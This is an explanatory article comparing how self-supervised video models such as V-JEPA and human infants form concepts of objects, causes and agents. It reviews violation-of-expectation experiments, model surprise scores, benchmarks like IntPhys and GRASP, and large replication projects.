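# Concept formation in self-supervised AI models and in infants

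## What is being compared, and when a learner has a concept

Concept formation is the process by which a learner comes to represent the world in terms of kinds of things, such as objects, causes and agents with goals. A concept is a representation that picks out the same kind of thing across changes of appearance, extends to new cases and supports further inferences. Developmental psychologists have long studied how human infants acquire these concepts. More recently, AI researchers have applied the psychologists' tests to neural networks that learn from raw video or text. The results matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people state their intentions in terms such as "agent", "preference" and "harm". A system whose concept of harm matched the human one only in familiar situations could follow an instruction to avoid harm during testing but violate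 it in a new situation.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts the ball is gone. Infants well under a year old tend to look longer at outcomes like this than at matched ones in which the ball is still there. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for a video model, which predicts the coming frames from the earlier ones. The test measures how far the prediction is from what the video then shows, and a larger error on the video with the missing ball corresponds to the infant's longer look. Whether these results show that both learners have object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight, depends on what looking time and prediction error measure, and on what counts as having a concept.

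### Learning by predicting what is hidden

Self-supervised learning is training in which the target comes from the data itself, so people don't have to label the data. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write the general recipe as (x_in, x_tar) = G(x), where the procedure G takes a raw sample x, such as a clip or a paragraph, and produces an input x_in and a target x_tar. Training then adjusts the network so that what it computes from the input is, on average, as close as possible to the target. With text, the input can be the opening of a sentence and the target the next word, so a language model that learns by predicting the next word is self-supervised. Dupoux and colleagues list both language modelling and video prediction as forms of learning by observation.

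With video, the designer has to choose what the network predicts. In masked pixel reconstruction, it predicts the hidden pixels. VideoMAEv2, a model of this type, divides video into blocks 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep. The network receives the visible blocks and predicts pixel values for the hidden ones, and training reduces the difference between those predictions and the rescaled true values.

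Latent prediction also hides part of the clip, but the target is the model's own learned representation of the hidden part, which is a long list of numbers. In V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, an encoder turns the visible part into a representation, and a predictor uses it to guess the representation of the hidden part. A second encoder receives the whole clip and produces the representation that the guess should match. If the encoders gave every clip the same representation, every guess would match its target, but the representations would be useless. This failure is called collapse, and V-JEPA's designers guard against it by making the second encoder a slow running average of the first.

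The target affects what the network has to keep track of. A pixel target penalises errors on every detail, including unpredictable ones such as the exact flicker of leaves behind the ball. With a latent target, the encoder can drop such details and keep what helps prediction, which may or may not include the things a person would call objects.

### From looking time to a surprise score

The violation-of-expectation method used with infants began as a challenge to Jean Piaget. He observed that babies under eight or nine months do not search for an object they have watched someone hide, and concluded that they could not yet represent a hidden object. But searching takes motor skill as well as knowledge, so in 1985 Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues measured looking time instead, and the method grew out of their experiment. The experimenter shows infants a possible event and an impossible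 (or unlikely) one, otherwise as similar as they can be made, and records which one they look at longer.

A longer look is weak evidence by itself, since the odd event may simply be more eye-catching. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the controls that psychologists use. Some keep the eye-catching feature but remove the violation. For example, infants look longer at a box that stays in mid-air after a hand lets go of it, but not if the hand keeps hold. Other controls give infants a way to explain the odd event. Infants look longer when a tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen without appearing in the screen's window, unless they have first seen two such rabbits and can work out that one stayed on each side.

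Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that the field should give up the method because a typical scene contains more features than any set of controls can rule out as the cause of the looking. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool that has been used in thousands of studies. Paulus's objection is strongest for elaborate social scenes, such as a false-belief experiment in which boxes slide about on their own. The case for object concepts is stronger because, as the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024) points out in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, infants' exploratory reaching agrees with their looking.

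For a model, the counterpart of looking time is the surprise score:

S = d(predicted representation, observed representation)

Here d is a measure of distance. Garrido and colleagues compute S repeatedly as a video runs. The model encodes a few past frames, predicts the representation of the next frames, and then encodes the actual next frames. S is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, predicted and actual. For VideoMAEv2, the lists contain pixel values. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) averages S over each video and measures accuracy as the share of pairs in which the possible video has the lower average, so guessing would give 50%.

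The score can rise for reasons unrelated to physics. For example, it spikes when a ball rolls into view, because the ball's arrival is hard to predict. Matched pairs of videos remove much of this effect, since the ball enters in both. On one benchmark, Garrido and colleagues also try several lengths of past context and keep the lowest error for each starting frame. *LeWorldModel* (2026) has a control closer to those in infant laboratories. In some clips an object abruptly changes colour, and in others it jumps to a random place, so the experimenters can compare a purely visual change with a physical violation. The jumps reliably raised the score above that of the unaltered clips.

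Even with good controls, the two measures are not equivalent. An infant can detect a violation without having predicted anything, by checking the outcome afterwards against its general understanding of how the world works. Margoni and colleagues think infants may switch between this and true prediction from one trial to the next. The model's surprise score measures only failed prediction. Also, an infant who has worked out that there were two rabbits is no longer surprised, but V-JEPA could show a comparable change only if the clue fell within the three or four seconds of video it processes at once.

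### Three tests of having a concept

Three tests follow from the definition of a concept, and a single good result in a surprise experiment does not meet all of them. The test of *constancy* is whether the representation holds when an object looks different, such as when the ball is in dim light, seen from the side, or half covered.

*Extension* is whether a concept carries over to new objects and settings. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If it has learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should also handle more balls, other shapes and a tilted box. The paper contrasts this with PhysNet, a network that needed 100,000 to 200,000 simulated scenes to learn whether a small tower of blocks would fall. PhysNet generalized from towers of two and three blocks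 to towers of four, but it could judge only whether they would fall.

The most demanding test is *use*, or whether the representation supports other inferences or actions. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes infants' earliest concepts in similar terms, as supporting actions on and inferences about things no one can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched.

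Object permanence shows how a learner could pass on constancy and fail on use. Suppose a network has learned only one regularity from a great deal of video: when a moving patch disappears at the edge of something, a similar patch comes out at the other side or is there when the cover lifts. The regularity holds for red balls and blue ones, in sun and in shade, and the network's error jumps when the ball is missing. But the network has no basis for concluding that a ball behind a screen would stop the screen from folding flat, that a second ball rolling in should hit the first, or that a hand reaching round should be able to bring it out. Its error on the vanishing ball could still be the same as that of a network that could draw these conclusions.

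Infants draw some inferences of this kind. At six months they look longer when a box vanishes from behind a screen, but not if they have seen the box move by itself and it could have slipped behind a second screen. Infants also explore more after an event violates their expectations. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, attribute this to a search for an explanation rather than to general arousal.

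Still, it would be odd to hold models to a standard that babies miss. Infants look longer at impossible disappearances months before they search for a hidden object. At about three and a half months, they are surprised when a tall object vanishes behind a short screen, but they are not surprised when it vanishes under a short tube until about fourteen months. Infants therefore acquire use and extension gradually, for one kind of event at a time. V-JEPA is further limited in use because it predicts "only as an observer", as Garrido and colleagues put it, and cannot take an action into account.

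### Core knowledge or general learning

Psychologists disagree about where infants' concepts come from. Core knowledge is the hypothesis that humans are born with, or develop very early, a few systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Spelke counts at least six, adding separate systems for social beings and for geometry. She holds that they work automatically and unconsciously from birth and guide later learning. Part of the evidence is that newborn infants and newly hatched chicks already represent objects that move out of view. Susan Carey accepts core systems but thinks their representations are too picture-like to explain all of infants' concepts, and argues for a further innate system that is more like language. Experience plays a larger role in Baillargeon's account, as Margoni and colleagues present it. Infants may know early that objects persist with all their properties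 but still have to learn which properties to keep track of, first for screens, then for containers, then for tubes.

The opposing view is that general learning mechanisms and ordinary experience are enough. Garrido and colleagues take V-JEPA's results as support for this view. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) instead object that treating core knowledge as the innate product of evolution does not explain how it develops in each child. Spelke replies that their standard is impossible to meet because researchers would have to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until someone rules it out. She also defines a cognitive system as innate if it is present and working at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to, and as learned if such encounters shape it.

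The debate over video models often blurs the distinction between innate content and innate learning machinery. Innate content is an expectation about the world, for instance that hidden objects persist. Innate learning machinery is whatever makes learning possible, such as senses, memory and a mechanism for prediction. Both camps accept some innate machinery, because a learner with none would learn nothing. Engineers gave V-JEPA a good deal of machinery by choosing its encoder, masking scheme and latent target, but it starts with no content about objects.

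So if V-JEPA develops object permanence, a learner with the same machinery and supply of video doesn't need innate content to do so. Infants might still have it. To find out, researchers have to study newborns and animals reared under controlled conditions, and test whether a model can learn object permanence from what a baby sees. Lake and colleagues leave open whether early concepts are innate or learned. They call these concepts "start-up software" and consider them important because a child has them before attempting harder tasks.

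### Rules for a fair comparison

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare at an object that floats, so the dropping may reflect only poor motor control. Firestone recommends putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on humans, and adapting the task to each. If a difference in performance remains after these adjustments, it is more likely to reflect a difference in competence. For example, trainers taught a chimpanzee sign language, which doesn't require a human vocal tract, but it still never acquired the grammar.

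The first requirement is that the two videos in a pair differ only in the violation, and that models see the same kinds of event as infants. Testing an untrained network is an easy way to check the videos. On GRASP, one of the benchmarks that Garrido and colleagues used, untrained networks averaged 58% on videos about physical support, and the team suspects that the networks exploited accidental differences between the videos. A trained model's score is meaningful only when compared with that of untrained networks.

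Task demands should match as well. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested the same abilities in more and less demanding ways, for example by having a model either produce an answer or choose between answers. The more demanding versions hid what smaller models could do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a related result, that prompting a language model with a question is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities it assigns.

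This matters when comparing V-JEPA with multimodal language models, which are trained mainly on text but also accept video. Garrido and colleagues could compute a surprise score for V-JEPA, but had to ask the language models in words which of two videos was impossible. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not pick a video 10 to 15% of the time, and each of these responses counted as an error. For Qwen2-VL, the team also checked the probabilities behind the answer, which were often near one half. That makes it less likely that the model had a clear preference that the answer format failed to capture, though the model still had to interpret the question.

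The last rule is to distinguish lacking an ability from failing to show it. Some videos in InfLevel, another benchmark, make sense only after an introductory clip that shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA's memory is too short to use that clip. Its failures on those videos are therefore not evidence that it lacks the concept. Similarly, six-month-olds failed one animated task until the experimenters added better depth cues.

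Success on a test can also be misleading. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if it would succeed reliably, and not by coincidence, under suitable conditions. For most of their tests, Garrido and colleagues used the length of past context that gave each model its best score on each property. That is a reasonable way to find out whether the information is there at all, but infants aren't told which property the next trial will test. With one fixed length, V-JEPA's scores fell somewhat but stayed above chance.

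Researchers also need a realistic picture of human abilities. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Infants under about eleven and a half months do not react when an object changes colour out of sight, so a model that misses the same change behaves like a ten-month-old rather than an adult in this respect.

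## What infants expect of objects, causes and agents

### Objects

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, so that only its two ends were visible. They repeated the display until the infants' looking time fell to a set level, a procedure called habituation. Then they removed the block and showed either one complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Either could have produced the earlier view, but the infants looked longer at the two short rods, so they had apparently taken the moving ends for parts of a single object. When the rod behind the block stood still, they showed no preference. The infants were therefore using the ends' shared motion to connect them, rather than their alignment or colour. When Alan Slater and colleagues ran the test with newborns in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the complete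 rod, as if they had seen two pieces. The ability to see a partly hidden object as whole therefore seems to develop in the first months of life, though either experience or the maturing visual system could be responsible.

The 1985 experiment by Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested what infants expect of an object that is entirely out of sight. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they habituated. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box weren't there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, but this difference vanished when the box stood out of the screen's way. Margoni and colleagues add that Baillargeon later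 found the effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months in infants who habituated quickly. To react this way, an infant has to use the hidden box to work out what the screen can do, which is the kind of inference the test of use requires.

In 1992, Spelke and colleagues found a similar inference in infants aged two and a half months. Baillargeon describes the experiment in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*. A ball rolled behind a screen on a platform where two boxes stood in a row. The nearer box stuck out above the screen. When the screen lifted, the ball was resting against either the near box or the far one, which it could have reached only by passing through the near one. Infants looked longer when the ball was against the far box.

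These early expectations are crude. At two and a half months, infants react when a toy mouse passes behind two separate screens without appearing in the gap between them. They don't react if a narrow strip joins the screens at the top or bottom, apparently because they treat the joined screens as one object and expect anything behind it to be hidden. By three months, they do react when the strip is at the top, because they have started to attend to the screen's lower edge.

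The best-known sequence of this kind concerns support. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, set out its four steps, following Baillargeon, to compare them with the progress of a network, which did not learn the rules in the same order:

- At 3 months, any contact will do. A box that merely touches the side of a platform counts as supported.
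- At about 5 months, the type of contact matters, and the box has to be on top.
- At 6.5 months, infants take the amount of overlap into account, and expect the box to stay up only if more than half of its base rests on the platform.
- At 12.5 months, they consider the box's shape and so how its weight is distributed. An L-shaped box can fall even if half of its base has support.

Baillargeon explains such sequences by the evidence available to infants at each age. On her account, infants are born with a specialised learning mechanism that sorts events into types, such as support or collision, and forms a simple all-or-none concept of each type. It then adds relevant variables one at a time. To add a variable, an infant needs to observe that an outcome occurs when some condition holds and doesn't occur when the condition fails. If she is right, the order in which infants add variables should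 depend on what they get to see and do. There would also be no single answer to whether a three-month-old has the concept of support, because the infant distinguishes a supported box from a floating one but makes mistakes about many cases in between.

### Causes

In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte studied a display in which one shape moves up to another and stops on contact, and the second shape immediately moves off. Adults see the first shape launch the second. If the second shape pauses briefly before moving, they tend to see two unrelated movements. The two displays are almost the same, and one shape doesn't actually push the other in either, so the causal impression comes from the observer.

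In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble habituated one group of six-month-olds to a film of a launch, in which a red brick struck a green brick and the green brick moved off at once. Another group saw the same film with a half-second delay before the green brick moved. Infants could tell these films apart by timing alone, so the experimenters then showed each group its own film in reverse. Reversal changes the direction of motion and the order of events equally in both films, but it changes which brick sets the other moving only in the launch. Infants recovered more interest when the launch was reversed. If they had registered only a sequence of movements, the two reversals should have interested them equally.

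This is good evidence that six-month-olds distinguish cause from mere sequence in one kind of event, but weaker evidence that they have a general concept of cause. Leslie and Keeble attributed the effect to a visual mechanism, which could be tuned to launching and not help infants recognize other causal relations, such as a switch turning on a lamp.

Infants also form expectations about collisions. Baillargeon and Laura Kotovsky rolled a cylinder down a ramp towards a toy bug on wheels. Infants of two and a half months are surprised if the bug stays still when hit, and also if it moves without being hit. Girls from about five and a half months and boys from about six and a half relate the size of the cylinder to the distance the bug travels. After seeing a medium cylinder send the bug halfway along the track, they expect a larger cylinder to send it farther, but are surprised if a smaller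 one does. Younger infants are surprised by neither result, even with all three cylinders in view.

A version for 11-month-olds included a control condition in which the medium cylinder had already sent the bug to the end of the track. Infants then looked equally long whether a small or a large cylinder did the same. They had no way of knowing how much less far the small cylinder should send the bug, so they had no reason to be surprised. If infants simply disliked seeing small things have large effects, they would have looked longer when the small cylinder did this in the control condition too.

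At about eight months, infants also start to expect objects that are taller than they are wide to stay put when hit. This rule is wrong for many tall objects. Baillargeon suspects that infants learn it from furniture, because at this age they begin pulling themselves up on table legs and crib bars, which don't give way.

### Agents

A hand reaching to the left for a teddy bear can be described as a movement to the left or as an attempt to get the bear. Amanda Woodward (1998) tested whether infants attend to the movement or the goal. Infants watched an arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys standing side by side. The experimenter then swapped the toys, so that the arm could either take a new path to the same toy or follow the old path to the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the arm reached for the other toy. Six-month-olds did the same, and at five months the effect was weaker.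 When a rod of about the same size as the arm touched the toys instead, nine-month-olds did not show this pattern.

The result could still reflect novelty. An infant who watches an arm grasp a bear twenty times has looked mostly at the bear, so the other toy is newer. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* supports this possibility with eye-tracking data showing that nine-month-olds spent more of the first phase looking at the toy that the agent approached. The best evidence against it comes from later versions of the experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe. If the second toy was absent during habituation, or if a screen hid it from the agent but not from the infant, infants looked equally at the two test events. The second toy was at least as new to them as before, but the agent had no longer passed it over in favour of the first. Infants therefore probably treat the reaching as a choice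 and take into account what the agent can see.

György Gergely and colleagues (1995) tested the efficiency expectation, that an agent will take the path that takes the least effort. On a screen, 12-month-olds saw a small circle jump over a barrier to join a large circle. Then the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump. Again, the unexpected action was the one they had already seen many times. A separate group first saw the same jump with no barrier in the way, and did not look longer at it in the test. Gergely Csibra and colleagues later found the same effect in nine-month-olds. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which researchers give to both infants and models, includes animated versions of the goal and efficiency tests.

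If agents avoid needless effort, the effort they accept should show how much they want something. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether ten-month-olds draw this conclusion. Infants watched an animated character that would clear a higher barrier for one target than for another, but reached both targets equally often. When both targets were then placed within easy reach, infants looked longer if the character approached the one for which it had been willing to do less. The same held when the effort depended on the steepness of a ramp or the width of a gap. Across the three experiments, with 80 infants in all, the movements differed but the relation between effort and value stayed the same, as the test of extension requires. The result is also an example of use, since infants never saw the character choose between the targets before the test and had to infer its preference from how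 much effort it would make for each.

Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) tested whether toddlers recognise that someone else's preference conflicts with their own, which none of the previous experiments requires. An experimenter tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of the toddlers, nearly all of whom preferred the crackers. For some of them, she acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers. She then held out her hand and asked for some food. Fourteen-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had acted delighted by. Eighteen-month-olds tended to give her the food she had seemed to like, including broccoli. The children responded by handing over food, so the usual doubts about looking time do not apply. But the task also demands more of them, and a 14-month-old might understand the experimenter's taste and still be unable to set aside their own.

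### What a longer look can show

Most of these findings depend on infants looking a little longer at one event than at another. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, measured how much longer by pooling 76 studies of physical and psychological expectations, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. For each study they calculated two differences:

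violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation trial

The second difference works as a measure of plain novelty because the expected event usually contains something new, such as a different path, but breaks no rule. Infants looked about two seconds (about 25%) longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The violation effect was 0.29 standard deviations and the novelty effect was 0.24, too close to tell apart.

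Kunin and colleagues found that the violation effect and the novelty effect vary with different factors, which would be unexpected if the violation effect were only a response to novelty. Infants who habituated faster showed a larger novelty effect, but their violation effect was no different. The violation effect was smaller in older infants, while age made no significant difference to the novelty effect. This is stronger evidence against the novelty account than any one control group could provide, though it is indirect. It shows that something besides novelty holds infants' attention, but not what they expected in any given experiment.

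The average effect is also small, and many of the studies were tiny. One paper contributed two studies with 16 infants in total. In samples that small, chance can hide a real effect or greatly exaggerate one. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. One found the lopsided pattern that arises when small studies with weak results go unpublished, and correcting for it reduced the violation effect to 0.17. Another found no bias. The pool of studies is also fairly narrow. Shari Liu or Yuyan Luo is the first author of 14 of its 33 papers, and Liu is also an author of the meta-analysis.

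Critics have proposed many low-level explanations for particular results. In the experiment where a tall rabbit fails to appear in a screen's high window, for example, infants might look only at the strip of the scene level with the rabbit's face. That strip crosses the window only when the rabbit is tall, so only the tall rabbit's event would show them something new. Margoni and colleagues reply that this would require infants never to look up at a large window, even when the screen is the only thing on the stage, and to forget the window between trials. They concede that someone can always invent another such explanation, but argue that only a few are plausible accounts of how infants see. They also point to the drawbridge experiment. If infants looked longer at the full swing because they had not finished taking it in, the slow habituators should have shown the effect most strongly, but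 the fast habituators did.

Infants' mistakes are perhaps the most persuasive evidence that they apply rules. In an experiment by Luo and Baillargeon (2005), three-month-olds watched a tall cylinder pass behind a screen with a large opening in its upper part. They looked longer when the cylinder appeared in the opening, as it should, than when it did not. Infants at that age attend to the screen's lower edge, which was unbroken, so they expected the cylinder to stay hidden. If they looked longer at impossible events because such events are strange, they would have looked longer when the cylinder failed to appear.

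Other measures don't always agree with looking time. *Investigating looking and social looking measures* compared infants who saw one object secretly switched for another with infants who only saw something new. Looking time rose by similar amounts in both groups, so in that setting it could not distinguish a violation from novelty. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used pupil widening as the sign of surprise. Eighteen-month-olds reacted to violations involving hidden objects, but ten-month-olds did not. That is hard to reconcile with object permanence at three and a half months, unless pupil size is a less sensitive measure at the younger age or the task was more demanding. Predictive gaze, where the eyes move ahead of an action, also disagrees with looking time in nine-month-olds who watch someone reach for a goal.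 The two measures can differ because infants can detect a violation without having predicted the outcome.

A failure to look longer is also hard to interpret. By six and a half months, infants know that a ball can't fit into a container half its width. But in one experiment they didn't look longer when a ball appeared to do so, because they had first watched several nearly identical trials in which the ball did fit. When the experimenters removed the container from those earlier trials, infants looked longer at the impossible event.

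A few experiments have found longer looking at the *expected* event. Margoni and colleagues suggest a reason in each case, such as that infants keep watch on a character who has behaved badly or turn away from an event that upsets them. They rightly call these suggestions tentative, because if researchers can explain a difference in either direction, their method risks being impossible to refute. Paulus treats a method as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. By that standard, the pooled results are reassuring, because Kunin and colleagues found a violation effect in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies, with no sign of a second cluster in which infants preferred the expected event.

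Looking times also limit how closely infants can be compared with models. According to Margoni and colleagues, they can show whether an event surprised infants, but not how much. If infants look four seconds longer at one violation and two seconds longer at another, the first did not necessarily surprise them more, because the difference may come from the number of warm-up trials or the complexity of the scene. A model's surprise score, however, is graded. Researchers can therefore compare which events surprise an infant and a model, but they have little basis for matching the size of the model's error to the length of the infant's look.

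### Repeating the tests in many laboratories

A large replication did not reproduce one of the most influential findings about infants' social understanding. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Critics objected that the climber bounced happily at the top, so infants might simply like the character associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against social cues and concluded that the preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal.

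Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that jointly run the same experiment, then organised a much larger test. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the 567 included in the analysis, 49.34% preferred the helper. The collaboration concluded that the effect in this procedure is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop.

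The new estimate deserves far more weight than the original because it comes from 567 infants rather than 28. However, it applies only to reaching in the hill scenario, and some later evidence suggests that infants do prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference for the helper in a scenario involving a ball, measured by looking instead of a single reach. In a second experiment, 11-month-olds did not reliably evaluate characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. The failed replication also does not show that infants misunderstood the climber's goal, since they may have understood it and not cared who helped.

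Other experiments suggest that infants have expectations about how agents treat one another. Nine-month-olds look longer when a person gives two items to one puppet and none to another than when each puppet gets one. They look equally long at both outcomes if the puppets are inanimate, or if the person only lifts covers to reveal items already in place. A second laboratory found much the same with ten-month-olds and animated triangles. However, infants could expect fair treatment without approving of it, and only the hill experiment was meant to measure approval.

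A second ManyBabies project tested whether toddlers anticipate an agent's action from what the agent knows. Several earlier experiments had suggested that toddlers look ahead to where a person will search, even when that person has a false belief, but a growing number of laboratories could not replicate them. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, therefore began with a simpler distinction, between an agent who knows something and one who doesn't. They tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In pilot studies both groups looked ahead to an agent's goal. In the main experiment the adults' anticipatory looks distinguished knowledge from ignorance, which shows that the procedure can detect the difference, but the toddlers' looks did not distinguish them in the way the team had predicted. The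 team, which includes Baillargeon, leaves open whether toddlers lack the distinction or can't apply it quickly enough to guide where they look.

The two projects fit a pattern in which the evidence that infants understand agents' goals is stronger than the evidence that they understand agents' knowledge or helpfulness. But neither project repeated Woodward's or Gergely's experiment, and the support for those findings comes from many smaller studies and the pooled analysis.

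### Object categories in the brain at two months

Brain imaging avoids some of the problems of measuring looking time because the infant doesn't have to prefer anything. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned awake infants as they watched pictures of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees and shopping carts. There were three pictures of each kind, taken from different viewpoints. After removing scans with too much head movement, the team compared data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds with scans of 17 adults.

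The team measured how similar the activity in each brain region was for every pair of pictures. In the ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects, two-month-olds already had more similar activity for two cats than for a cat and a tree. This remained true after the team allowed for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The activity also separated animals from inanimate things, and its correlation with a perfect animate–inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Looking-time studies had not found that distinction in infants younger than about ten months. A neighbouring region towards the side of the brain, which also responds to objects in adults, was not organised this way in either infant group, so the categories did not develop in a simple progression from early visual areas to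 later ones.

This result is impressive by the test of constancy, since the grouping holds across different examples and viewpoints. But it doesn't show whether a two-month-old expects a cat to move by itself or a cart to stay where someone left it. The word "animate" also calls for caution, because the brain activity of all three groups placed a rubber duck with the animals. Adults know that a rubber duck isn't alive, so this part of the brain seems to group things largely by appearance.

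The team also compared the infants' activity with that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Trained versions matched the infants better than untrained ones, and the pattern was similar whether the network had learned from labelled pictures or by self-supervision. This shows that ordinary images contain enough information to form such categories without labels, but not that infants learned theirs that way. Two-month-olds have had little visual experience and still see poorly, and O'Doherty and colleagues think some of the structure may be there from birth.

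### The ages together

The table gives the age at which each study obtained its result. A more sensitive test could lower many of these ages.

| Age | Result | Study | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Brain activity groups pictures by category | O’Doherty and colleagues | Brain imaging |
| 2.5 months | A ball can't pass through a box behind a screen | Spelke and colleagues (1992) | Looking time |
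| 2.5 months | An object moves if hit and stays put if not | Baillargeon | Looking time |
| 3 months | Any contact supports a box | Support sequence | Looking time |
| 3.5 months | A hidden box stops a screen (fast habituators only) | Baillargeon (1987) | Looking time |
| 4 months | Two ends that move together belong to one rod | Kellman and Spelke (1983) | Looking time |
| About 5 months | A supported box has to be on top | Support sequence | Looking time |
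| 5.5 months | A hidden box stops a screen | Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) | Looking time |
| 5.5–6.5 months | A larger cylinder sends an object farther | Baillargeon | Looking time |
| 6 months | Launching differs from mere sequence | Leslie and Keeble (1987) | Looking time |
| 6 months | A reach is for an object, not a place | Woodward (1998) | Looking time |
| 6.5 months | The amount of overlap matters for support | Support sequence | Looking time |
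| 10 months | Greater effort means a more valued goal | Liu and colleagues (2017) | Looking time |
| 12 months | An agent takes the direct path when nothing blocks it | Gergely and colleagues (1995) | Looking time |
| 12.5 months | Shape and weight distribution matter for support | Support sequence | Looking time |
| 18 months | Another person can like a different food | Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) | Handing over food |
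| 5.5–10.5 months | No preference for helpers in the hill scenario | ManyBabies, 567 infants | Reaching |
| 18–27 months | No predicted difference between knowing and ignorant agents | Schuwerk and colleagues | Anticipatory looking |

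## Surprise tests on video models

### From supplied objects to learned ones

In 2018 Ronan Riochet and colleagues released IntPhys, a benchmark that adapts the violation-of-expectation method to video models. Its simulated videos test object permanence, shape constancy (objects keep their shape) and continuity (objects move along unbroken paths). Simulation can make an impossible video match a possible one pixel by pixel except for the violation, which happens either in plain view or behind a screen.

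Some early models for such tests used segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. One, which Riochet and colleagues published in 2020, still chose the wrong video in 12% of object-permanence pairs and 41% of continuity pairs. Another, PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues presented in 2022, gave each object its own numerical code and learned to predict how the codes would change. It reacted to violations of several physical principles, but its success depended on these separate codes. PLATO had learned how objects behave, but its designers had supplied the division of the scene into objects. Models that predicted raw pixels without masks or object codes did poorly. These results seemed to favour the core knowledge hypothesis, since a learner apparently needed to start with some representation of objects.

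### What V-JEPA learned from video

V-JEPA receives no masks. Garrido and colleagues trained it on clips of up to three seconds, each made of 16 frames. During training, rectangular blocks hide parts of the picture for the whole length of the clip, some covering 15% of the frame and others 70%. Training reduces the error

L = | P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part) |

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the second encoder. The bars stand for the same sum of absolute differences as in the surprise score.

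The surprise score S is therefore the training error with the later frames hidden. The team computed it every two frames and summarised each video by its average or maximum surprise.

V-JEPA was never trained to forecast, because its training always left part of every frame visible. When the researchers also hid the last quarter of each training clip, which should have prepared the model better, its scores on IntPhys fell slightly.

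The team used IntPhys and two other benchmarks. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos covering ten properties, and InfLevel, which Baillargeon co-authored, has about 4,000 videos of real objects covering three. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. It was the only model to beat untrained networks reliably on all three. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly above untrained networks.

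These averages cover very uneven results. To compare properties, the team trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on instructional videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks:

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
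| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
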